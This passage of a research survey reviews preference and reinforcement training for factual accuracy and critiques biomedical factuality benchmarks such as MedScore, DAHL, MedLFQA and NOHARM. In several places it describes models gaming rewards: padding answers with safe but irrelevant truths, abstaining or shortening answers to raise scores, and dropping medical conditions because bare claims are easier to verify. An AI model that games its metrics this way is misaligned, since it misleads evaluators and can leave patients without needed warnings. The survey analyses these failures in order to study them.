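They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best. But their main measure subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and also gives abstentions no value, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth half a correct answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. Someone who needs reliable answers about drug doses might well prefer that model.

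The effect of the three-level reward depended on whether the model had documents to read. The next table shows averages over CRAG and three question sets not used in training.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Correct without documents | Wrong without documents | Correct with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 37.7% | 54.1% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
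| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% |

Without documents, the three-level reward mostly turned wrong answers into abstentions. With documents, it also produced more correct answers, presumably because the model learned to use the evidence in its prompt. The two-level reward produced the most correct answers in both cases, partly because the model stopped abstaining. Without documents, this also led to more wrong answers than before training.

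Abstaining from a whole answer works badly for long-form questions, where a model usually knows part of the answer. In *Only Say What You Know* by Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), an abstention method lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average F1@K from 61.5 to 24.2 on five sets of long-form prompts. The team instead trains the model to abstain from individual claims. VeriScore checks each step of the model's written reasoning, and the team labels the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer to drop or soften whatever depends on unreliable steps. SFT on these examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning and write the answer accordingly, and it raised Llama's F1@K to 71.8.

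### Padding with safe truths

When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration lawyer and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A claim checker scores such an answer highly for precision and detail. The version rewarded for precision and detail but not relevance had the best precision in their table, 74.5%, probably because it behaved the same way. GPT-4o preferred that version's answers only 36.9% of the time, the lowest figure of any version.

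Their remedy, the relevance term, raised the win rate above 50% but lowered precision by a few points. The term compares whole answers, so a useful answer can still contain padding. Amatya and colleagues retrained the method on a smaller budget and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. For all the long-answer methods they tested, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also uses a relevance judge, but applies it to the answer that remains after filtering claims by the model's stated confidence.

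In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) judge relevance sentence by sentence. Their method, FORK, starts with a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain. Each point carries one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences making the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its credit reaches a threshold set by a language model. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with the share of rubric points covered. If the same rule applied to claims, the padded answer in the earlier example would have a precision of 15/30, or 0.5, instead of 0.83.

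FORK produced answers 2.6 times shorter than those from a reward for rubric coverage alone, and they covered about as many points. On held-out medical questions, its win rate against the untrained model was 68.0%, compared with 10.6% for the coverage reward. These results are good evidence that FORK reduces padding, but weaker evidence about its effect on factual errors, because a language model judged correctness without consulting any sources.

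A binary reward discourages padding. An error-free answer already has the maximum score, so adding another true statement can't raise the score and brings a small risk of error. When Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced the binary reward with the percentage of claims that no document contradicted, their model began to add true but less relevant statements.

### Whether the gains hold up in other hands

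Luo and colleagues retrained several models with GRPO-style rewards as baselines for their method. The table shows average F1@K across their five prompt sets.

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward | Their SFT method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

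In the rerun, reinforcement learning clearly helped Llama but did almost nothing for the two smaller Qwen models, for which Chen, Asai and colleagues report large gains. The change of measure can't explain the difference. If Qwen3-8B's biographies went from 8.8 correct claims out of 30.0 to 8.6 out of 13.6, their F1@20 should have risen from about 0.35 to 0.51, but the rerun's F1@K rose only from 0.399 to 0.401. The two teams may have used different training data or settings, but the binary reward's effect on these models is less certain than the original results suggest.

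Luo and colleagues' own method scored highest for every model without reinforcement learning. It also shortened the Qwen models' final answers by 56% to 63%. F1@K gives no credit for true claims beyond $K$, so it may not measure all of the information lost.

In Amatya and colleagues' common test, almost no method significantly beat the untrained model. Three of the methods tested use online reinforcement learning, and they conclude that the design of the reward matters more than whether training is online. Their version of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies only from 35.8% to 36.9% and produced fewer supported claims than before. This version had a tenth of the original training, so the result does not refute the published gain. But its accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by about 18 points, which suggests that a reward designed for long answers can harm short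 ones.

The main experiments with these rewards used open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They don't show how the rewards would affect much larger frontier models, or whether the developers of those models use these rewards.

### When DPO did better at following a supplied text

Gupta and Gupta compared the methods on a different task in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026). They first had Qwen2.5-1.5B answer questions from memory and kept the 1,089 that it answered correctly. For each question, they then supplied a passage that contradicted the correct answer and recorded whether the model gave the passage's answer or its original one. The score is the share of these answers that matched the passage.

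The untrained model scored 55.8%. Five versions of GRPO scored between 56.3% and 59.5%, SFT on conflicting passages scored 62.0%, and DPO scored 64.6%, a gain of about 9 points. On ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs, DPO raised the score by about 38 points, from 58.6% to 96.4%, and four other models reached between 94% and 98%.

This experiment measures faithfulness to a given passage. If the passage claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model scores by repeating the claim, so a perfect score would mean accepting every false passage. The result is relevant to summaries and retrieval-augmented answers, where the model should follow its source. It is not evidence that DPO reduces the false claims a model makes from memory. A model trained to accept any passage could also become less factual when retrieval returns a false one.

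It is also a limited test of GRPO. Four of the five versions rewarded related skills, such as answering questions correctly or citing evidence, rather than following a conflicting passage. The fifth did reward following the passage, but gained less than a point in a single run, possibly because the model seldom gave the passage's answer during training and so GRPO had little to reinforce. Gupta and Gupta tested this explanation by first using SFT to make such answers more common. GRPO then added only 0.1 points, so a lack of suitable answers can't be the whole explanation.

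The researchers also looked for the source of DPO's gain inside the model. In the model's activations before DPO, they found a direction that separates cases where the model follows the passage from cases where it follows memory. Subtracting this direction from the DPO-trained model removed most of the improvement. Adding it to the original model recovered 35% of the improvement without serious side effects. DPO seems largely to have strengthened an ability the model already had.

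## How false claims are measured in biomedical answers

Most of the experiments so far scored biographies or answers to general questions. To find out whether the gains extend to medicine, researchers first have to count the false claims in medical answers. This is harder than checking a biography against Wikipedia, because a medical claim is often true only for a certain dose, patient or year.

Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, give the example of a claim that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours. The best passage a search finds may state the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The two agree for someone who weighs between 40 and 80 kg, but a claim checker has to work that out without knowing the patient's weight. Other passages describe the general population when the claim is about pregnant women. Studies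 and guidelines also contradict each other, and advice that follows one year's guideline may contradict the next year's.

An answer can also do harm when every claim in it is true. A reply about chest pain might correctly list five possible causes, and so score 100% on factual precision, but never tell the reader to call an ambulance.

### How splitting an answer can lose a condition

Claim checkers add a problem of their own when they split an answer into atomic claims. Take this invented piece of advice:

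> If you are more than 20 weeks pregnant, do not take ibuprofen for a headache unless your doctor recommends it.

| Method | Resulting claim | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into the smallest parts | You are more than 20 weeks pregnant. | No evidence, because no reference text describes this reader |
| | You should not take ibuprofen for a headache. | Refuted, because ibuprofen is a common headache treatment |
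| Keeping the condition | People more than 20 weeks pregnant should not take ibuprofen for a headache unless a doctor recommends it. | Supported |

The first method gives sound advice a factual precision of zero, and it can also miss a dangerous error. If a model writes that ibuprofen is safe for a headache in the last month of pregnancy, and the splitter keeps only "ibuprofen is safe for a headache", the checker will probably accept the shortened claim. A model trained on such scores could learn to leave out conditions, since advice without them is easier to verify.

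Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) found in *MedScore* that splitting real answers into separate claims can change their meaning. In one answer, doctors might recommend a specialist more familiar with a patient's tests if those tests were rare or uncommon. GPT-4o-mini, using FActScore's instructions, split this into three claims: "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". The first two present a possibility as a fact, and the third omits the condition that the tests are rare or uncommon.

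The prompt for the team's alternative, MedScore, contains eight medical examples and calls for claims that keep their conditions and make sense on their own. The team tested MedScore on 300 patient questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors reply. A large Llama model, instructed to keep the medical advice the same, had rewritten the doctors' replies in the style of a chatbot.

Annotators then checked the claims from three of these answers. They accepted 14 of FActScore's 75 claims as valid (19%) and 28 of MedScore's 39 (72%). VeriScore, which several reinforcement-learning studies used as a reward, produced only ten claims, nine of them valid. On the full set, VeriScore extracted no claims from 15% of the answers. Three answers are too few to give exact rates, and the annotators used the team's own definition of a valid claim, but the examples clearly show the problem with how FActScore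 splits answers into claims.

The next table shows how much the average share of claims judged true in the same set of answers changes with the method. It leaves out any answer from which a splitter extracted no claims.

| Splitter | GPT-4o's memory | OpenBioLLM's memory | The doctor's own reply | Retrieved medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 32.0% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 45.3% |
| MedScore | 70.5% | 95.1% | 93.4% | 63.0% |
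| VeriScore | 81.9% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 65.2% |

The scores range from 32% to 95%. OpenBioLLM, a model trained on medical text, accepted most of the invalid claims as well as the valid ones. The last column is the most troubling, because retrieval is the usual way to check facts at scale. If the doctors' replies were mostly right, a checker that rejects more than a third of the claims is making many mistakes. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues attribute most of these wrong rejections to the search failing to find a relevant passage. A medical factuality score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which splitter, evidence and judge produced it.

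### DAHL

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, adapted FActScore's method to biomedical research. They built the question set and the scoring system as follows.

1. GPT-4 read 2,519 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals, and wrote possible exam questions about each.
2. The team removed questions that made sense only alongside the paper, such as those that mention "this study". This left 8,573 questions in 29 categories, from anaesthesia to surgery.
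3. The tested model answers each question. A script deletes repeated sentences and any sentence that the length limit cut off.
4. GPT-4o splits the answer into atomic claims.
5. A checker from the search company Perplexity, built on Llama-3-8B, looks at each claim separately and uses online documents to label it true or false.
6. The share of true claims in each answer is averaged over all the answers to give the DAHL score.

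An answer with six true claims out of eight scores 0.75, and one with three out of three scores 1. Each answer counts equally, so the average for the two is 0.875, although nine of the eleven claims (82%) are true.

To test the system, two people scored 99 answers by hand using reliable biomedical sources. Their scores correlated at 0.55 with the automatic scores, which Seo and colleagues describe as moderate to strong. With only 99 answers, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.40 and 0.67. If both sets of scores are roughly normally distributed, the system and the human judges would put two random answers in the same order about 69% of the time. As with FActScore's checker, this level of agreement may be good enough for ranking models, but it is a weak basis for building preference pairs.

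The human judges used the surrounding text to interpret each claim, whereas the checker received each claim alone and tended to label claims such as "This patient is not aware of the procedure" as false or unknown. Splitting also differed, with people dividing "The patient is completely unconscious and immobile" into two claims and GPT-4o leaving it as one. Seo and colleagues call GPT-4o a reliable splitter because its number of claims did not differ significantly from the human count, but a splitter can produce a similar number of claims without those claims being sound.

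### What a DAHL score leaves out

DAHL excludes non-committal answers such as "I don't know" from scoring. As with FActScore, a model can raise its score by declining the harder questions, so a study that uses DAHL to test preference training has to report how many questions each model answered.

The system also discards a whole answer if the checker labels any of its claims "unknown", so it tends to discard long answers more often. If 3% of claims get that label at random, about 74% of answers with 10 claims remain, but only about 54% of those with 20.

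Like FActScore, DAHL measures only precision. A list of a drug's side effects can score 1 even if it omits the most dangerous one. The original tests also limited answers to 256 tokens, so a warning at the end might have been cut off without lowering the score.

Most of the tested models had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, because the team wanted to measure knowledge separately from the ability to follow instructions. Such models tend to continue a text more than answer a question. In one published example, the model describes an invented study of 215,077 births at a single hospital, with exact figures for how many had complete records. Inventing research is a real failure, but a patient using a chat model may encounter a different kind.

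GPT-4o, a chat model, scored highest, at 93.7%. Qwen-2 72B followed with 90.0%, and the others scored between 73.6% and 88.7%. GPT-4o's answers averaged 2,321 characters, about twice the length of the other models' answers. That looks too long for the 256-token limit, so the limit may not have applied to GPT-4o, although the paper reports identical settings for every model. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but DAHL's questions and method can still be used with newer models.

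### Must-have and nice-to-have statements

*OLAPH* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach with its dataset MedLFQA, which starts from what a good answer should contain. The dataset combines 4,948 patients' questions from four existing collections. Each question has a reference answer and two lists of statements, labelled must-have and nice-to-have. An answer must include the must-have statements to be medically accurate, and the nice-to-have statements are supplementary.

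Let $M$ be the must-have statements for a question and $N$ the nice-to-have ones. For an answer $y$,

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \frac{|\{s \in M : y \text{ implies } s\}|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{Hallucination} = \frac{|\{s \in M \cup N : y \text{ contradicts } s\}|}{|M| + |N|}$$

One question asks about Lexapro, an antidepressant. The must-have statements are that it mainly treats depression and generalised anxiety disorder, and that patients should consult a healthcare provider before stopping it or changing the dose. Two nice-to-have statements cover how to take it and its side effects. The table applies the formulas to invented answers.

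| Answer | Comprehensiveness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| It treats depression and generalised anxiety disorder, and you can stop without asking anyone | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The same, without the remark about stopping | 1/2 | 0 |
| The same as the second, plus a false claim that it cures asthma | 1/2 | 0 |
| It treats both conditions, and you should ask your provider before stopping or changing the dose | 2/2 | 0 |

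MedLFQA penalises the missing warning, which DAHL would not count. But it misses the invented asthma cure, because no statement on either list mentions asthma. Each question has about five statements, so many false claims in a long answer could go uncounted. *When Rubrics Fail (2026)* examines a similar problem in medical benchmarks that score answers against a list of criteria, such as LiveMedBench.

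The reference material can also be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers to about 80% of the questions, and doctors curated the statements for only 201. Three medical experts compared GPT-4's answers with expert-written ones on that smaller set and found that GPT-4's were better reasoned and left out less. This suggests that GPT-4's answers are generally good, but they can still contain errors, and MedLFQA would penalise a model for contradicting those errors. Jeong and colleagues also acknowledge that the statements are fixed, so they will not reflect later changes in medical advice.

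BioBERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical text, checks whether an answer implies or contradicts each statement. It costs far less to use than a larger model, but it was trained for this task on general sentence pairs and may misclassify medical ones.

### Questions tied to a textbook paragraph

Fixing the evidence in advance also avoids an uncertain search. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) took paragraphs from public-domain medical textbooks and had a 70B Llama model write a question and answer from each. Medically trained annotators compared all 5,543 pairs with their source paragraphs.

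They classed 1,090 pairs (19.7%) as hallucinated. The model had the evidence in its prompt, so this figure measures how faithfully it used that evidence when writing test items, not how often it makes errors in answers to patients. Their definition of hallucination covers irrelevant content and departures from the instructions as well as false claims. The count is also close to the 1,102 comments and disputes that annotators recorded, so it may include almost any objection to an item.

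In a second experiment, eight models answered the open-ended questions: Phi-4, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Scout, Falcon 3 10B and two internal systems. Clinicians saw the reference answer and the eight anonymous answers in random order. They ranked the answers and labelled each one Good, Okay or Bad.

Colelough and colleagues report that the hallucination rate fell from 27.1% at 1 billion parameters to 9.3% at 70 billion, and the share of Bad labels fell from 15.4% to 4.1%. They do not publish a rate for each of the eight models. None of the six public models is as small as 1 billion parameters, so the figures for that size must come from an internal system or from a model outside the list. The paper cites a table for the rates, but the table contains only annotation counts and agreement scores. The claim that larger models hallucinate less is plausible, but readers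 can't check it from these results.

Models also produced 6% to 9% more hallucinations on "inverse" questions, such as which tuberculosis drug is not safe for a patient with HIV instead of which one is safe.

Across the eight models, those with higher hallucination rates tended to get worse labels from clinicians. The rank correlation was −0.71 (p = 0.058), so chance could still explain it. Some relationship was also to be expected, because the clinicians could see the reference answer when they chose the labels.

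Clinicians' preferences between individual answers were much less consistent. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings, averaged between 0.06 and 0.18 depending on the type of question. Ignoring ties, two clinicians would order a pair of answers the same way 53% of the time at a tau of 0.06 and 59% at 0.18. They agreed better on the Good, Okay and Bad labels (a weighted kappa of 0.57 to 0.61), and the five most active annotators each ranked the models in nearly the same overall order as the whole group. A preference pair built from one clinician's ranking would therefore be very noisy, even if thousands of rankings together can show which model is better.

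Fixed evidence makes a claim easier to check, but some of that evidence, such as older public-domain textbooks, may be out of date. A model that gives newer advice would then appear to be wrong.

### What clinicians' labels show about automatic checkers

MedExpert (2025) contains long answers labelled by specialists. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), clinicians wrote 108 questions about young adult mental health and prenatal care, and five models answered each. Clinicians highlighted false spans in the 540 answers and explained what was wrong. They also recorded omissions and rated the possible harm from mild to life-threatening.

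Huang, Dai and colleagues used these labels to test a claim checker that combined MedScore's claim splitting, 30 million medical passages, a strong search model and GPT-5.4 as the judge. It refuted only 17% of the claims that clinicians marked as false. Its F1 was 8.4 out of 100, which implies that about one in 18 of its refutations matched a clinician's label. On SciFact-Open, where experts wrote short claims about research findings, the same system scored 72.5.

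Some of the checker's apparent false alarms may have been errors that the clinicians overlooked. On a subset of MedExpert that five clinicians double-checked, its F1 rose to 35.2 and over half of its refutations were right. The subset may contain a larger share of errors, which would also raise the score. But the checker still found only 26% of the marked errors there, so more complete labels don't solve its main problem, missed errors. Larger judges and medical fine-tuning didn't solve it either.

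Changing the search model, with the same answers and judge, raised the share of supported claims on this subset from 65.0% to 78.3%. A difference that large could be mistaken for an impressive gain from preference training, so the model needs to be scored with the same checker before and after training.

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) give direct evidence that human labels are incomplete. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers labelled chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. GPT-5 then looked for errors they had missed. New reviewers judged 834 sections, nearly all chosen because the first labels conflicted with each other or with GPT-5's. Medical experts found an error in 84% of these sections and fact-checkers in 75%. In most cases, a typical first annotator had marked the section as correct. GPT-5 missed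 about a quarter of the errors the experts found. Cecil and Freedman found a similar pattern of missing labels when they applied the method to MedExpert.

The reviewers saw comments describing the suspected errors before giving a verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with the comments. Two experts judged the same 114 sections and gave the same verdict on 92, but nearly all of those verdicts were "error". Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement.

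### Measuring omissions

Clinical recommendations provide the best evidence that omissions matter. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tests models on 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Experts rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A model loses credit for recommending a harmful action and for leaving out an important one.

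The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the models. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The team also scored an imaginary adviser that recommended nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. This adviser makes no false claims, so a measure of factual precision could not detect the danger.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) uses a dataset of mental health chatbot replies with separate labels for hallucinations and omissions. Clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers found hallucinations in 2.0% of 4,418 samples and omissions in 3.7% of 3,368. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4 in 60 scenarios.

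Deciding whether an omission matters takes judgement, which makes automatic labelling difficult. *OmitEHR* (2026) looks for omissions in summaries of hospital stays. GPT-5-mini first labelled how fully each sentence in a patient's notes was reflected in the clinician's summary. Two clinicians labelled 300 sentences in the same way. They agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.65, but with GPT-5-mini at only 0.45 and 0.41.

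| Dataset or method | Unit labelled | Evidence | Judge | Do omissions count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAHL | Atomic claim | Online documents | Model built on Llama-3-8B | No |
| MedScore | Claim with its condition | A model's memory, a doctor's reply or medical texts | Language model | No |
| MedLFQA | Must-have or nice-to-have statement | Reference answers, mostly by GPT-4 | BioBERT | Yes, for must-have statements |
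| Textbook benchmark | Question–answer pair or whole answer | Source paragraph or reference answer | Medically trained annotators | Not separately |
| MedExpert | Span, plus a record of omissions | Specialist knowledge | Clinicians | Yes, with severity |
| Cecil and Freedman's set | Section of an answer | Medical expertise or published sources | Mixed annotators, then reviewers | No |
| NOHARM | Recommended action | Specialists' ratings | Ratings by 29 physicians | Yes, with severity |
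| Mental health set | Whole reply | Annotators' judgement | Clinicians, administrators, patients and caregivers | Yes, separately |

Because DAHL misses omissions and MedLFQA misses most invented details, a study of preference training would be more informative if it used both. If DAHL's score rose while MedLFQA's comprehensiveness score fell, the model would probably have become more accurate by saying less. Clinicians would still need to check a blinded sample of answers from before and after training.

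## Does the training help with open-ended biomedical answers?

Studies of preference training in medicine address three questions. Some researchers train a model on medical preference pairs and test the medical answers it writes. Others train on general material, such as biographies, and check whether the gain carries over to medicine. A third group trains on medical pairs but tests with multiple-choice questions, so their results are relevant to written answers only if gains on multiple-choice tests carry over to written ones.

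### Training and testing on medical answers

In early work, Tian and colleagues used FactTune to train Llama 2 on medical questions, which cut the false facts in its medical answers by more than half. Human checkers confirmed an improvement for Llama 1.

Jeong and colleagues went further with OLAPH, the training method they published alongside MedLFQA. It uses only answers that the model itself writes:

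1. The model writes six answers to each question, one by deterministic decoding and five by random sampling.
2. Automatic metrics score each answer against the reference answer and its must-have and nice-to-have statements.
3. SFT trains the model to imitate its own highest-scoring answers.
4. The model answers again, a score threshold divides the new answers into preferred and dispreferred ones, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.
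5. The updated model writes new answers, and the DPO step repeats at a lower learning rate.

The score that ranks the answers is a weighted sum:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1\,(\text{shared words}) + \alpha_2\,(\text{similar meaning}) + \alpha_3\,(\text{comprehensiveness} - \text{hallucination})$$

Only the last term directly concerns medical facts. The other two reward resemblance to the reference answer, which is usually GPT-4's, so an answer can score higher for sounding like GPT-4.

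MedLFQA has no training set, so the team held out one of its five question sets at a time and trained on the others. They tested two general models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and three biomedical ones. The table shows comprehensiveness minus hallucination before and after one step of OLAPH, on a scale from −100 to 100.

| Held-out questions | Llama 2 | Mistral | Meditron | Self-BioRAG | BioMistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
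| LiveQA | 16.1 → 42.3 | 19.1 → 33.6 | −1.0 → 33.3 | 28.3 → 46.6 | −45.3 → 38.1 |
| MedicationQA | −2.4 → 14.1 | 13.1 → 35.0 | −12.0 → 25.3 | 14.6 → 26.9 | −74.2 → 42 |
| HealthSearchQA | 24.8 → 36.4 | 57.4 → 67.6 | −8.7 → 0.3 | 34.0 → 46.6 | −17.8 → 53.7 |
| K-QA, doctors' answers | 0.8 → 38.2 | 15.8 → 50.4 | −10.8 → 42.6 | 33.3 → 42.3 | −26.0 → 51.1 |
| K-QA, GPT-4's answers | −18.6 → −5.2 | −14.4 → 54.9 | −25.4 → 19.1 | 10.1 → 24.7 | −45.1 → 19.5 |

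All 25 scores rose, but the largest gains probably have little to do with medical knowledge. BioMistral's score of −74.2 means that its answers were classified as contradicting at least 74% of the reference statements, whereas a model that merely knows little would leave most of them out. Its answers on that set also shared almost no words with the references. It was probably not writing proper answers, and the BioBERT classifier may have mistaken nonsense for contradiction. Self-BioRAG had already trained on long-form answers, so its gains of 9 to 18 points better show what the method does for a working model.

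The gains also varied with the held-out set. Excluding BioMistral, they averaged about 34 points on the two K-QA sets, 23 on LiveQA and MedicationQA, and 11 on HealthSearchQA. The K-QA sets come from the same collection of patients' questions, and when one was held out, the other seems to have stayed in the training data. HealthSearchQA contains 62% of all the questions, so the models tested on it had the least training data. Both points suggest that part of the gain depends on training on many similar questions.

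It is also unclear how much of the improvement in the table comes from DPO. When the paper tracks BioMistral through training, it labels DPO "Step 2" and repeated DPO "Step 3". If the table uses the same numbering, its one-step gains would come from SFT alone. BioMistral's scores levelled off after Step 2 and reached GPT-4's level after Step 3.

A test with FActScore, which was not used to choose the training answers, is more informative about DPO. GPT-3.5 checked the models' claims against Wikipedia and, because Wikipedia may lack medical detail, against a collection of PubMed abstracts, full papers, clinical guidelines and textbooks. SFT lowered the score at first, but repeated DPO then raised it well above its starting point, which is good evidence that preference training had an effect that imitation did not.

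Jeong and colleagues conclude that a 7B model can match medical experts' answers in factuality, but their measure is a weak test of this. In the MedScore team's tests, FActScore's way of splitting answers into claims led a retrieval-based checker to reject more than half the claims in doctors' replies, so a model could match doctors on such a score without being as accurate. The score also had no penalty for short answers, and the main results do not include clinicians' assessments of the tuned models' answers.

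### Wrong exam options as rejected answers

DPO did much worse in an experiment from Tanna and Jindal's *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026). They had three small models answer US medical licensing questions from MedQA by writing the answer itself, such as "ceftriaxone", instead of choosing a letter. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct exam option and the rejected answer was one of the three wrong options, picked at random. The table gives the share of 500 test answers that they counted as exact matches.

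| Training | Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 40.5% | 56.5% |
| SFT | 68.0% | 57.0% | 77.5% |
| DPO | 60.0% | 64.0% | 63.0% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 65.0% | training collapsed |

DPO scored 8 points below SFT for Phi-3-mini and 14.5 below for Qwen2.5, but 7 points above it for Llama. Each DPO figure comes from a single run, but the differences all exceed two standard errors for 500 questions, so the effect probably varies between models. The paper does not specify whether DPO started from the untrained model or the SFT model. If it started from the untrained model, DPO improved all three models, though it improved Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5 less than SFT did. If it started from the SFT model, it reversed part of those two models' gains from SFT.

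Tanna and Jindal blame the use of random wrong options as rejected answers. They argue that a strong model learns little from rejecting an arbitrary wrong answer and would learn more from rejecting a near miss, such as penicillin G in place of ceftriaxone. The training loss is consistent with this explanation. After about 400 steps, it fell to 0.066 for Phi-3-mini and 0.030 for Qwen2.5, which at $\beta = 0.1$ corresponds to margins of roughly 27 and 35. The models had learned to separate the right options from the wrong ones almost perfectly, but they were still worse than the SFT models at producing the right ones. Tanna and Jindal did not try near misses as rejected answers, so their explanation remains untested.

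Their own method uses GRPO with a reward based on medical concepts. A program finds the concepts in an answer and looks them up in the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue that gives synonyms the same identifier. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" therefore count as one concept, and heparin and warfarin as two. With $C_y$ as the set of concepts in the answer and $C_{y^*}$ as the set in the reference,

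$$R_{\text{concept}} = \frac{2\,|C_y \cap C_{y^*}|}{|C_y| + |C_{y^*}|}$$

If the reference contains only ceftriaxone, and an answer mentions ceftriaxone, vancomycin and meningitis, the reward is 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Extra detail lowers the reward by the same amount whether it is true or false. The reward also does not depend on how an answer uses a concept, so "do not give ceftriaxone" could earn full credit.

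A language-model judge supplies 60% of the total reward, partly to catch such problems. It assigns a probability to each score from 0 to 5, and the reward is supposed to be high when high scores are the most probable. The printed formula is one minus the normalised entropy of those probabilities, which measures only how concentrated they are. An answer would therefore earn the same reward whether the judge put all the probability on 0 or all of it on 5. If the code follows the formula, this part of the reward doesn't track quality.

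GRPO's two-point lead over SFT for Phi-3-mini could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), so the paper emphasises token F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference, which rose 39%, from 0.145 with SFT to 0.202 with GRPO. These figures are hard to reconcile with the exact-match scores. An answer identical to the reference has a token F1 of 1, so the average token F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches, yet the SFT model has an average token F1 of 0.145 and an exact-match score of 68%. The "exact match" score probably counts any answer that contains the reference.

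In that case, a model can raise its token F1 just by writing less. Shortening an answer that contains a three-word reference from 40 words to 27 raises its token F1 from 0.14 to 0.20, an increase about the size of the reported gain. Neither measure counts false claims in the rest of the answer. The study's "transfer" to PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, involved new training on PubMedQA, so it shows that the reward can be reused but not that a trained model's gains carry over to other questions.

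DPO had more success with clinical tasks in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, where Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared it with SFT on Llama 3 and Mistral. DPO significantly improved clinical reasoning, summarisation and triage. On simple text classification, SFT raised the F1 score by 0.35 for Llama 3 and 0.24 for Mistral, and DPO gave no further improvement. This difference is plausible, since a rejected example adds little information when there are only a few possible labels, and more when answers can be partly right. But better performance on a clinical task does not necessarily mean fewer false claims in a long reply to a patient.

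### From biographies and general questions to medicine

In Tian and colleagues' cross-test, training Llama 2 Chat on biographies left the number of false claims in its medical answers almost unchanged, but 100 questions were too few to rule out a modest effect. If the number of false claims per answer varies roughly as a Poisson count, the standard error of the difference is about 0.37 claims per answer, so the test would probably have missed a 10% reduction. Even the drop after training on medical questions was only 1.3 standard errors.

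Other evidence on this question is indirect. Mask-DPO's gains extended to biographies, but training on distant topics helped less than training on nearby ones. If the hypothesis about preference training is right, a general habit, such as leaving out doubtful details, should carry over more easily than the ability to pick the right drug.

Amatya and colleagues found that five general factuality methods produced hardly any gain even on general questions, so there was little improvement that could carry over to medical ones.

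Their separate rerun of FLAME, on a 70B model, reproduced its gain in factuality. Factual precision on biographies reached 54.2%, above the published 47.9%. However, the model's answers won only 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons with the ordinary recipe, compared with the 51.2% Lin and colleagues reported. The rerun used a different judge and substitutes for FLAME's unreleased reward models, which may explain some of the difference. If making general answers more accurate does make them less helpful, a medical test would need to check whether the tuned model still gives the warnings and instructions a patient needs.

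General checkers may carry over even less well than general training, since Chundru and Biswas's HaluEval detector was close to chance on biomedical claims.

### From multiple choice to written answers

In a multiple-choice question, the model only has to pick the correct answer from a list. Suppose a model is asked for the best drug for an infection. When it writes freely, it gives 20% probability to a wrong drug that is not among the options, 3% to the correct drug and 1% to each of the three wrong options. It gets the multiple-choice question right, because the correct drug is the most probable of the four options. In a written answer, it would name the correct drug only 3% of the time. The multiple-choice test also doesn't check dosage, warnings or anything else a written answer would contain.

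Ning, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MedTrust-RAG*, measured both the errors in the model's written reasoning and its multiple-choice accuracy, which allows a rare comparison of the two. Their system retrieves medical documents, and a verifier model then produces either reasoning with citations or a statement that the evidence is insufficient. In the second case, the system searches again, for up to three rounds. A second model uses the verified reasoning to choose an option. If verification keeps failing, that model answers from memory.

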